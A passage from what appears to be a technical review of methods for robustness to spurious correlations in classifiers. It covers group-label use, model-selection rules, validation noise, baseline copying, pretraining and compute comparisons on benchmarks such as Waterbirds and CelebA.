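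This is not a strict bound, however, because a method without labels can beat one particular way of using them. In the results of *Learning from Failure*, LfF had higher mean group accuracy than GroupDRO in 11 of 12 cases, which covered Colored MNIST and two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 at four correlation strengths each. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GroupDRO, which is designed to improve the worst group rather than the mean.

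The most direct way to test a method that uses labels is to compare it with a simple method given the same labels. On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues measured mean group accuracies of 80.3% for ERM, 87.4% for group upweighting (their name for reweighting) and 88.5% for GroupDRO. Reweighting accounts for 7.1 points of GroupDRO's 8.2-point gain over ERM, and the remaining 1.1 points could be noise because each method was run only once. On MultiNLI, reweighting did not beat ERM, so GroupDRO's gain there seems to come from the way it uses the labels.

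Balancing the classes is an even simpler control, and it needs no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters* cites earlier work suggesting that it can improve robustness across groups. This is plausible for CelebA, where non-blond faces far outnumber blond ones. A method presented as inferring hidden groups should at least beat class balancing.

Delzer and Bender come close to comparing methods with equal labels. They applied five correction methods to the same ERM models on nine datasets and gave four of the methods the true group labels. Mean group accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 64.7% before correction, 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with GroupDRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC (which removes the shortcut's direction from the activations) and 78.9% with RR-ClArC. These differences are some evidence about the methods themselves, although DFR had no held-out data and GroupDRO started from a network that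 had already learned the shortcut instead of training from scratch.

CFKD averaged 84.1% and ranked first on six of the nine datasets. Its 5.2-point lead over RR-ClArC is harder to interpret because only CFKD had the teacher. A useful follow-up would test DFR with its final layer fitted on the teacher's balanced training data. Bender also co-developed CFKD, so an independent replication would help.

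### Seven methods and a baseline in 2021

Shrestha and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of methods with and without shortcut labels. They used one architecture per dataset and a grid search for every method. The score for the first two datasets is mean group accuracy. The third, GQA-OOD, consists of questions about photographs, and its score is the average of the accuracy on common ("head") and rare ("tail") answers.

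They also included three other methods. RUBi trains a second branch to predict the answer from the shortcut alone, and makes the main network learn more from examples where that branch fails. LNL ("learning not to learn") penalises the network if another model can predict the shortcut from the network's features. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, which is meant to keep the network from relying only on the dominant features.

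| Method | Shortcut labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| LfF | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

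GroupDRO beats the ERM baseline by 8.2 points on CelebA but trails it by 14.8 on Biased MNIST. LfF is worse than ERM on CelebA and far better on Biased MNIST. None of the five methods given labels beats ERM on either of the last two datasets.

LfF and spectral decoupling are marked "No" in the second column, but they also benefited from group information, because Shrestha and colleagues tuned every method on validation accuracy with the groups weighted equally.

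The Biased MNIST scores are averages over runs, each with one of the seven cues labelled and the other six hidden. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of labelling by comparing accuracy on images where a cue agreed with the digit and images where it did not. For every cue except the digit's position, the gap was larger when the cue was hidden. Group upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi had small gaps for the labelled cue and large ones for the hidden cues. LNL and IRM had similar gaps for labelled and hidden cues, and did not improve on ERM.

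A label for background colour helped only with background colour. A dataset with only one known shortcut cannot reveal this limitation, because the score covers only the labelled shortcut.

### When the groups multiply

Labelling everything did not solve the problem. As Shrestha and colleagues labelled more cues on Biased MNIST, GroupDRO, RUBi and IRM got worse. LNL and group upweighting did not, but all five methods stayed below ERM throughout.

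GQA-OOD allows a similar test on natural images because its questions can be grouped in several ways. The simplest is to split them into head and tail. The others group them by question type, by answer, or by the combination of question type and main concept.

| Method | Head or tail (2 groups) | Question type (115) | Answer (1,833) | Type and concept (133,328) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 43.3 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 24.2 |
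| GroupDRO | 46.9 | 10.8 | 28.6 | 19.4 |
| RUBi | 44.1 | 5.6 | – | 22.6 |
| LNL | 42.9 | 32.4 | – | 10.7 |
| IRM | 47.2 | 40.4 | 35.8 | 33.8 |

ERM scores 44.8 however the groups are defined, so GroupDRO and IRM both beat it when there are two groups. They also match or slightly exceed spectral decoupling's 46.9. GroupDRO's 26.4 in the main comparison is the average of this good result and three very bad ones. GroupDRO fails on this dataset with some definitions of the groups but not with others, which the average alone does not show.

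The number of groups can't be the whole explanation, because GroupDRO does much worse with 115 groups than with 1,833, and RUBi does much worse with 115 than with 133,328. The content of the groups must matter too, although these experiments do not show how. Each configuration also had only one run.

### Is it better to avoid labels?

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the field should focus on methods that do not use shortcut labels in training, because the labels cost extra and the methods that use them "perform worse on realistic settings". The extra cost is hard to dispute, but the claim about performance is based on results from Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, and the two-group results on GQA-OOD weaken it.

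Later label-free methods perform better. In the results that Garg and colleagues compiled in June 2026, GEORGE, a 2020 method that finds groups by clustering a network's features, has a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA. ExMap, a 2024 method that clusters explanation heatmaps, reaches 92.5% and 84.4%. Garg and colleagues' own method, NCT, separates easy examples from hard ones in a tree-shaped classifier and reaches 88.0% and 86.1%. They tuned NCT without group labels, so its results are a stricter test of label-free learning than the 2021 experiments.

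GroupDRO scores 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA in the same table. On a five-class Colored MNIST with 25 groups, it scores 78.5%, ahead of GEORGE at 76.4% and NCT at 72.9%, though its standard deviation is 4.5 points. So the best label-free result is slightly above GroupDRO's on Waterbirds and below it on the other two datasets. For all three datasets, Garg and colleagues took every figure except NCT's from earlier papers, so differences of one or two points mean little.

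Delzer and Bender's results are also evidence against a general preference for label-free methods. GroupDRO improved mean group accuracy on all nine of their datasets, although most had only eight training images in each minority group. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on one version of CelebA to 17.3 on a version of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the hospital is the shortcut. They did not test LfF, JTT or any other method that infers groups from training errors, so their study does not show which approach would have done better.

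The 2021 advice depends mainly on a test with several known shortcuts and labels for only some of them, and neither 2026 paper repeats that test. For a single known shortcut with a handful of groups, the later evidence gives no reason to discard existing labels. The advice is still plausible when there may be other, unlabelled shortcuts, but its strongest support remains LfF's 14.6-point gain on Biased MNIST, which is one synthetic dataset, using a small network.

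## How hyperparameters and final models are chosen

Group labels can affect a method's results even when the method doesn't train on them. To run LfF on Waterbirds, researchers have to choose a learning rate, a weight decay and the value of q in its biased loss, and each run produces a series of checkpoints. Trying 20 settings and saving 50 checkpoints for each would give 1,000 candidate networks, only one of which goes into the results table. If the researchers choose the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images, they are using those images' group labels to select the model.

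The size of this effect depends on how much the candidates differ, and for LfF on CelebA they differ a lot. With the default q of 0.7, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, but low accuracy on the other three groups. They could not reproduce the published results, and got their best mean group accuracy with q = 0.1. At that setting, the biased network is hardly biased. When it gives an image's correct label a probability of 10%, the gradient multiplier p^q is 0.79, compared with 0.20 at the default. Shrestha and colleagues add that *Learning from Failure* does not explain how Nam and colleagues selected their models.

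### Four rules for selecting a model

Researchers choose the candidate with the highest value of one of these scores on the validation set:

- average accuracy, with every validation example counted equally
- worst-class accuracy, the minimum, over the labels y, of the accuracy on all validation examples with label y
- worst-group accuracy, over the annotated groups
- estimated worst-group accuracy, over groups that an algorithm has inferred

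Average and worst-class accuracy require only class labels. The next table shows both for three invented CelebA models, calculated using the real validation group sizes (in brackets).

| Model | Non-blond women (8,535) | Non-blond men (8,276) | Blond women (2,874) | Blond men (182) | Average | Worst-class | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 99 | 92 | 45 | **95.8** | 89.2 | 45 |
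| B | 93 | 97 | 95 | 60 | 94.7 | **92.9** | 60 |
| C | 91 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 92.2 | 90.8 | **88** |

Each rule selects a different model. Worst-class accuracy reflects model A's poor recognition of blond hair in general, but it doesn't reveal that model B fails on 40% of blond men, because they make up only 6% of the blond faces.

Waterbirds is a much easier case for the rules that do not use group labels. Its validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. A model that used only the background would have 50% average and worst-class accuracy on these images, compared with 95% average accuracy on data with the training skew. Sagawa and colleagues knew the groups when they built the validation set, so anyone who tunes on it benefits from that knowledge without seeing a group label. A result on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that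 a method can be tuned without group information.

### What recent papers do

In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose SCER, which adds a penalty to GroupDRO's loss when the classifier relies on feature differences between backgrounds within a class. They choose every method's settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. For a fair comparison, they do this even for ERM and several other baselines that they classify as using no group labels in training or validation.

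Selecting models with group labels is fair if the aim is to compare training objectives, since every objective gets the same help. It's misleading for readers without group labels, who could train ERM or JTT but could not identify the checkpoint that produced the published score. It also blurs the supervision tiers, because a method that needs no group labels in training moves up a tier once they are used to tune it.

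Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, select models by worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing. Their method retrains a network's last layer on a class-balanced sample from half of the validation set, with weights based on the network's uncertainty, and they use the other half for selection. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is already split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 92.2%, close to the 92.9% they list for DFR, which uses group labels to balance the groups. On CelebA, where blond men remain rare after class balancing, the method reaches 84.4%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. The result without group labels therefore looks strongest on the dataset whose validation set was already balanced within each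 class.

Some evidence suggests that selecting models without group labels lowers worst-group accuracy very little. Ye and colleagues list results for BAM, a method that gives extra weight to the errors of a deliberately biased model, both with and without validation group labels. Without them, BAM selects the model with the smallest difference between class accuracies. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy is 71.2% with group labels and 70.8% without, a gap well within the standard deviation of about 1.5 points. On CivilComments, it is 79.3% in both cases, with identical average accuracies and standard deviations, so both rules probably selected the same models. This evidence covers only one method and two datasets, though MultiNLI does include a very rare group, entailments with negation words, which make up 0.7% of its examples.

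Garg and colleagues tune their tree-shaped classifier, NCT, on an estimate of worst-group accuracy. After one split, a two-class tree has four branches, an easy and a hard one for each class. NCT assigns each validation image to the branch it predicts for that image, and the estimate is the lowest accuracy in any branch. Every image in a branch gets the same predicted class, so a branch's accuracy is, for example, the share of images predicted to be waterbirds that really are waterbirds. True worst-group accuracy is instead based on the share of each true group, such as waterbirds on land, that the model classifies correctly. The two scores can differ, although Garg and colleagues report that the estimate tracks the true score closely on their benchmarks. They also warn that the estimate can collapse faster than the true score and end the tree's growth too early.

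Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that methods which refit the last layer usually choose a checkpoint before the refit. This can discard a checkpoint that has good features but poor worst-group accuracy because of a bad final layer. ProME instead fits a new group-balanced layer to every saved checkpoint and then compares the results. It trains its features without group labels, but it uses a group-labelled validation set to track candidates, fit the new layers, tune their regularisation and choose the final model. Calling such a method "free of training group labels" is accurate but omits most of the ways it uses group labels.

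### How much the choice of rule can change

Shrestha and colleagues tested this directly in 2021. They defined a score that can shift its weight between common and rare groups:

Acc(α) = Σ p(g)^α · acc(g) / Σ p(g)^α

Here p(g) is the share of the training data in group g. At α = 0 every group has equal weight, and at α = 1 each group is weighted by its share of the training data. Negative values give rarer groups more weight, and values above 1 exaggerate the training imbalance. With CelebA's group sizes, the weights are as follows.

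| α | Non-blond faces | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6% | 5.5% | 90.8% |
| −0.5 | 18.5% | 16.1% | 65.4% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 73.6% | 21.2% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 85.1% | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 91.2% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 5.2% | 0.02% |

For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each combination of three learning rates and three weight decays. For each of the seven values of α, they chose the network with the highest Acc(α) on the validation set and measured its test accuracy on blond men and on the other groups.

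On CelebA, group upweighting, GroupDRO and RUBi varied most on blond men. These are three of the four methods that clearly beat ERM there, so much of their benefit depends on tuning with a score that gives blond men enough weight. LfF varied a lot on both blond men and the common groups. LNL and IRM varied least, but neither improved on ERM, so they had little benefit to lose from bad tuning.

On Biased MNIST, however, the same learning rate (10⁻³) and weight decay (10⁻⁵) worked best for every method, and other settings lowered accuracy on both common and rare groups. Earlier work had found that group upweighting and GroupDRO need low learning rates and strong weight decay, but they did not need them on this dataset. Someone who copied those recommended settings to Biased MNIST would have underrated both methods.

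The experiment varied only two settings, and each CelebA network was trained once, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between runs. It still shows why a paper has to state its selection rule, because different rules can pick quite different classifiers from the same nine networks, and any of them could be reported as "GroupDRO on CelebA".

### Tuning on the test distribution

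Selecting models on data that resemble the test set can reward a new shortcut. On the test set of the two-class Colored MNIST, a model that recognises every digit is right only 75% of the time because of the flipped labels, while a model that reads the colour and gives the opposite answer is right 90% of the time. Researchers who selected models by accuracy on such data would therefore choose the model that relies on colour.

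Park and colleagues avoid this in their version by balancing the colours in the validation set. Even so, one of their baselines, PDE (progressive data expansion), averages 76.6% test accuracy. That is slightly more than a model can expect without using colour, which suggests that PDE gains some accuracy by using colour in reverse.

Visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, had this problem on a larger scale. In 2018 Agrawal and colleagues released VQA-CP, a dataset meant to expose models that guess from the question without looking at the image. The common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets. Many researchers then used the test set to choose their models. A model can do well there by avoiding answers that were common in training, which takes no more understanding of the image than repeating them. Shrestha and colleagues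 cite this as a way for systems to succeed by exploiting the biases they are supposed to overcome.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si et al., 2022) introduced the VQA-VS benchmark, partly to end the practice of selecting models on shifted test data. The benchmark has several test sets, each of which shifts a different shortcut, so a single model evaluated on all of them has less to gain from reversing any one shortcut.

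### Noise in the validation score

Worst-group accuracy depends on the smallest groups, so it is a noisy basis for selection. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n independent examples is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. If a model's accuracy on them is 85%, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 133), or 3.1 points, and a 95% range is about 6 points either way. If half of the validation set is used for retraining, as in the method of Ye and colleagues, about 66 of these birds remain for selection and the standard error rises to 4.4 points.

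The score can become useless in small datasets. A validation set of 200 images with a 1% minority group contains only two images from that group, so accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 85% on the group would score 100% about 72% of the time, 50% about 26% of the time and 0% about 2% of the time.

Well-known datasets can also have very small groups. Ye and colleagues also test on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where each group combines a diagnosis ("finding" or "no finding") with one of six combinations of race and gender. The six "no finding" groups share only 49 images in the validation set and 54 in the test set, so at least one has eight or fewer validation images and at least one has nine or fewer test images. In a group of nine, one image changes accuracy by 11 points, while the worst-group accuracies they report for their method and DFR differ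 by less than one point (73.6% and 72.7%).

Selecting the highest of many noisy scores also adds an upward bias. Suppose a researcher tries 20 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 85% on the 133 waterbirds on land, and the errors in their measured accuracies are independent and roughly normal. The highest of the 20 validation accuracies would on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 91%, even though the selected configuration is no better than the rest.

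Suppose one configuration has a true accuracy of 85% and the other 19 have 82%. Under the same assumptions, the researcher would select the best configuration only about 19% of the time. With ten times as many minority images, that would rise to about 83%.

Assuming independence overstates the inflation, because all 20 models are tested on the same 133 birds, and models trained in similar ways tend to get the same birds wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it from about 6 points to 3. Neighbouring checkpoints of the same run are probably correlated even more strongly, so 1,000 candidates produce far less inflation than 1,000 independent ones would.

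Choosing a model by its validation score inflates that score. A test set not used for selection still gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance, though the researcher may have discarded a better model. If the researcher used the test set to choose the model, the published score is inflated too.

Garg and colleagues allow for some of this noise in their procedure. They keep a deeper tree as long as its estimated worst-group accuracy is no more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far. With an accuracy of 85% on 133 images, the rule would accept a drop of 6.1 points. This keeps chance fluctuations from stopping the tree early, but the wide margin also shows that a validation set of this size can't reliably detect small differences in accuracy.

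### Search budgets and seeds

A longer search helps even when validation measures worst-group accuracy perfectly. Suppose a method's worst-group accuracy varies across random configurations with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five configurations would be 5.8 points above the method's average, and the best of 20 would be 9.3 points above. A new method tuned with 20 trials would then beat an identical baseline tuned with five by 3.5 points.

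Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave the best-known demonstration that tuning matters in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods that learn from several sources of data and must work on a new one. When they tuned ERM as carefully as the specialised methods, it performed about as well as those methods or better. Many of the published gains over ERM had apparently depended on weak baselines. Beating a weakly tuned ERM therefore proves little, although on shortcut problems a method that uses group labels can often beat ERM by a wide margin.

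Equal search budgets are hard to define because methods have different numbers of settings. Shrestha and colleagues first searched 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each method, then searched the method's own settings with the best combination fixed. ERM has no settings of its own, so its search ended after the first stage. The two-stage search also misses cases where a method needs a different learning rate once its own settings change. For GQA-OOD, they searched on 10% of the training data and assumed the results would hold for the full set.

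Park and colleagues follow the DomainBed protocol and draw all of a method's hyperparameters at random together. Besides the learning rate and batch size, GroupDRO has one hyperparameter to search, JTT has two, and SCER, their own method, has three. The same number of draws therefore covers SCER's range more thinly than GroupDRO's, which should put SCER at a disadvantage.

The range of values searched matters as much as the number of draws. Park and colleagues search over training JTT's first model for 20% to 80% of the training steps. On CelebA, with 30,000 steps and batches of at least 64 images, that is at least 2.4 passes through the training data. If JTT works best when its first model stops after a single pass, more draws from this range would never find that setting.

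After choosing the settings, Park and colleagues train each method with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the mean when results vary widely. On their hardest version of Colored MNIST, where colour follows the label in 99% of the training data, PDE has a mean worst-group accuracy of 47.5% with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. A 95% confidence interval for that mean would run from about 25% to 70%. SCER's mean of 56.0% is well inside that range, so its 8.5-point lead over PDE may be due to chance. Its lead over GroupDRO, which has a mean of 38.7% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, is much more convincing.

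These standard deviations also exclude variation from the hyperparameter search. All three runs use settings from one random search, and a new search might have chosen different ones. Repeating the search for each run would show how much a method's score depends on luck in the search, but it would triple the compute needed for tuning.

### What copied numbers do to a table

A published score depends on all of these choices but doesn't show them, and a paper that copies the score inherits them. The table below shows worst-group accuracies that three recent papers report for the same methods. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Park and colleagues take their figures from SubpopBench, which ran all of the methods itself. Garg and colleagues collected theirs from several earlier papers, and the ERM and JTT figures in Ye and colleagues are identical to those in Liu and colleagues.

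| Dataset | Method | Park and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 72.6 | 63.3 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 72.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 78.6 | – | 90.7 |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6 | 47.2 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | JTT | 70.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| CelebA | LfF | 53.0 | 77.2 | – |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 89.0 | – | 89.3 |
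| CelebA | DFR | 90.4 | 88.3 | 86.9 |

On Waterbirds, JTT's gain over ERM is 2.9 points in one paper, 14.1 in another and 23.4 in the third. The 23.4-point gain compares ERM and JTT results from different sources. On CelebA, LfF is either 9.6 points worse than ERM or 30.0 points better, depending on the paper. DFR's results are fairly stable across all three papers, perhaps because it has less to tune.

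Baseline results copied from other papers can determine which method ranks first. SCER scores 91.2% on Waterbirds, which Park and colleagues describe as the best result in their comparison. They use SubpopBench's figure of 78.6% for GroupDRO, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% in 2019. With that figure, SCER would have come second. SubpopBench's figure is arguably the better choice, since its protocol is closer to the one Park and colleagues used for SCER. Still, a 12.6-point lead that becomes a 0.2-point deficit when one number changes is poor evidence for SCER. Park and colleagues' own experiment on Colored MNIST with 95% agreement is a cleaner test. Turning off SCER's added terms leaves GroupDRO, and worst-group accuracy falls from 72.8% to 70.7%, so the added terms add about two points there.

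A comparison can also favour a method if its results are copied from the paper that introduced it. Park and colleagues did this for PDE and for ElRep, which penalises large values in a network's final features, on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Both methods beat ERM by at least 6.8 points on all three datasets. Park and colleagues ran the methods themselves on MetaShift (cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor backgrounds), MultiNLI and Colored MNIST. On MetaShift, PDE fell 4.5 points below ERM and ElRep fell 10.5 points below. On MultiNLI, PDE was one point below ERM and ElRep matched it. Both methods beat ERM on Colored MNIST. The inventors may have tuned their methods better than outsiders did, or the methods may suit the datasets on which they were developed, but the table doesn't show which.

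Garg and colleagues ran baselines themselves on only two datasets, for which they found no published numbers, and they gave those baselines the same tuning budget as NCT. One dataset is ISIC, a set of skin-lesion images scored by AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one). NCT scores highest there at 0.959, but EIIL, a method that infers groups before training on them, scores 0.958 with a standard deviation of 0.007. On the other dataset, a version of MNIST with most of the 8s removed, NCT scores 93.7%, lower than three of the five baselines they ran.

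Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of evidence more clearly. Their main comparison uses published baselines under their original protocols, and they test the parts of ProME in separate matched experiments. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% for ProME, against 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. If the 83.9% comes from the main comparison, the 3.1-point gain is no larger than the differences between published figures for the same method, and the matched experiments are better evidence of whether ProME's ideas work.

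## Backbones, pretraining and compute

Published scores for two methods on the same dataset may come from different networks. Shrestha and colleagues describe a case on CelebA in which Nam and colleagues tested LfF with a ResNet-18, while the spectral decoupling paper used a ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters. The spectral decoupling paper compared the two methods without accounting for this difference. Nobody measured how much the larger network contributed. When Shrestha and colleagues compared both methods using a ResNet-18, spectral decoupling still led LfF by 10.8 points.

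The architecture can also determine whether a model can use a shortcut. On Biased MNIST, the network barely used the digit's position until Shrestha and colleagues added CoordConv layers, which supply each pixel's coordinates. The smallest accuracy gap with these layers (11.1 points) was larger than the largest gap without them (8.7 points).

The original network hardly relied on position, so labelling the position cue had little to correct. This probably explains why labelling had not helped in their other experiments. A method tested on that network would seem good at ignoring position whatever its training objective.

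### What pretraining contributes

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained the same ResNet-50 from five starting points: random weights, supervised pretraining on ImageNet, and three methods of pretraining on ImageNet without labels. They then refitted the last layer with DFR so the scores would reflect the quality of the network's features. The networks trained from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and on FMOW, a set of satellite images, but were much closer to the pretrained networks on CelebA. Supervised pretraining did best, and the label-free methods were close to it.

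On Waterbirds, models get most of the features they need from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and fitted a new last layer on group-balanced validation images, without using the Waterbirds training images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds first. For a larger network, a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-22k, it was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Many of the Waterbirds species are classes in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned to recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns better features.

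Pretraining can also change a method's apparent gain. Ye and colleagues applied their last-layer method to a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers (ViTs). The ResNet-50 figures match their Waterbirds results, so the ViT figures presumably come from Waterbirds too.

| Backbone | Pretraining | ERM | Their method | Gain | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 72.6 | 92.2 | 19.6 | 72% |
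| ViT-base | ImageNet-1K | 49.4 | 86.4 | 37.0 | 73% |
| ViT-base | ImageNet-21K | 69.9 | 86.8 | 16.9 | 56% |

Changing the ViT's pretraining data cuts the method's gain over the baseline by more than half. Almost all of that change comes from the baseline, since the method's own score moves by only 0.4 points. The method would look twice as effective in a paper that reported only the middle row as in one that reported only the bottom row.

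Specifying the architecture and pretraining data does not determine the baseline either. Izmailov and colleagues cite an earlier worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-22k (another name for ImageNet-21K). That is 19 points above the ERM score in the bottom row, presumably because of differences in the fine-tuning or the exact checkpoint.

Pretraining on images with captions does not remove the problem. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify birds without training on Waterbirds by comparing each photograph with a description of each class. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), one CLIP model used this way has an average accuracy of 75.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. Some of that gap may reflect associations between birds and backgrounds in the pretraining data, and some may reflect trouble telling certain species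 apart. Fitting a last layer on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy to 57.1% when backgrounds matched the birds in 95% of training images, but lowered it to 31.3% when they matched in all of them.

The best pretraining also depends on the dataset. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), a paper on compressing training sets, reports results for classifiers trained on one random image per class. On Waterbirds, these classifiers scored 71.9% with CLIP and 57.1% with DINOv2, a model pretrained on images alone. On Spawrious, a dataset of dogs with misleading backgrounds, they scored 46.2% with CLIP and 68.1% with DINOv2. The scores vary by 4 to 9 points between runs, but the gaps between the two models are larger, at about 15 and 22 points.

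### Model size and fine-tuning

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models with more parameters than they need are especially prone to shortcuts, because they can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the relevant features. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of model size depends on how researchers balance the classes. The study fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 87.7 million parameters) on Waterbirds and CelebA, and five sizes of the language model BERT (4.4 to 109 million) on CivilComments and MultiNLI.

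With suitable balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, increasing model size made little difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, with the largest drop on CivilComments.

The suitable kind of class balancing depends on which class contains the rare group. One option, subsetting, discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. On Waterbirds, this cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56, which hurts a group that was already small. On CelebA, it discards only non-blond faces, so all 1,387 blond men remain and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

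Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often. On CelebA and CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the few examples in the rare group. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, without early stopping, so a paper with a shorter schedule could reasonably report that upsampling works. Their best balanced ERM model on CelebA, which did not use group labels in its training loss, reached 74.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 47% for the ERM baselines in older papers. It differed from those baselines in both backbone and balancing.

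*A²* (2026) tests DINOv2 backbones on a version of MetaShift where all the training cats are indoors and all the training dogs are outdoors. The test set reverses this pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| DINOv2 backbone | Parameters | No mitigation | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 79.2 | 70.4 |
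| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 76.8 | – |

Moving from ViT-S to ViT-L adds 23 points, while DFR helps none of the three backbones even though it uses group labels. *A²* proposes cropping each image to the region the network attends to. Combined with DFR, this cropping raises ViT-S to 67.7%, about the same as ViT-B with no mitigation. Enlarging the input from 224 to 518 pixels a side adds 3 to 6 points to the first three backbones without any mitigation, but it also takes more compute.

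It is less clear how often the backbone changes the ranking of methods. LaBonte and colleagues repeated their balancing experiments with ResNet and Swin Transformer models and found that accuracies differed but the order of methods was typically the same. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), however, whitening and standardisation performed comparably on CelebA with a DINO ViT-B/16, unlike in the main comparison with other backbones. Standardisation gives all of a network's features the same variance, and whitening also removes the correlations between them.

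### What equal compute would mean

Some mitigation methods train the whole network, some retrain only the last layer, and some edit a finished model. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that GroupDRO can change the backbone while DFR's second stage cannot, and that high worst-group accuracy does not show that the backbone ignores the shortcut in either case.

GroupDRO seems to change the features less than one might expect. Izmailov and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for GroupDRO. After they refitted each model's last layer with DFR, ERM scored 91.1% and GroupDRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, no method that trained the whole network beat ERM by more than one or two points after DFR. Most of GroupDRO's advantage apparently lies in its last layer, which takes far less compute to train than the rest of the network.

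A rough calculation shows how much less compute is needed. Updating a network on an image takes about three times as much compute as running the network on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. LaBonte and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for 100 epochs, which is 479,500 image updates, equivalent to about 1.44 million forward passes. The table uses this ERM run as its unit of compute and excludes tuning.

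| Method | Work required | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | One full training run | 1 |
| LfF | Two networks trained side by side | 2 |
| JTT | A first model, then a run with repeated errors | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| DFR | An ERM run, then one pass over 1,199 validation images | 1.001 |
| P-ClArC | An ERM run, then passes over a labelled sample | Just above 1 |

The JTT figures are calculated assuming that the first model trains for 50 epochs and misclassifies 240 images, and that the second run includes each of those images 20 times. Each epoch of the second run then has 9,355 images instead of 4,795. "The same training length" could mean that the second run has as many epochs as ERM, in which case JTT uses 2.5 units of compute, or that it has as many steps, in which case JTT uses 1.5.

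Whether two methods use equal compute also depends on what the researcher starts with. If the starting point is only a pretrained backbone, DFR's compute must include the ERM run that Kirichenko and colleagues use as its first stage. With enough compute to train two networks of the same size, a researcher could train LfF's pair or use DFR with a backbone that takes about twice as much compute to train. That would be a fair comparison of what each method can achieve with the same compute, but not of the two methods on the same backbone.

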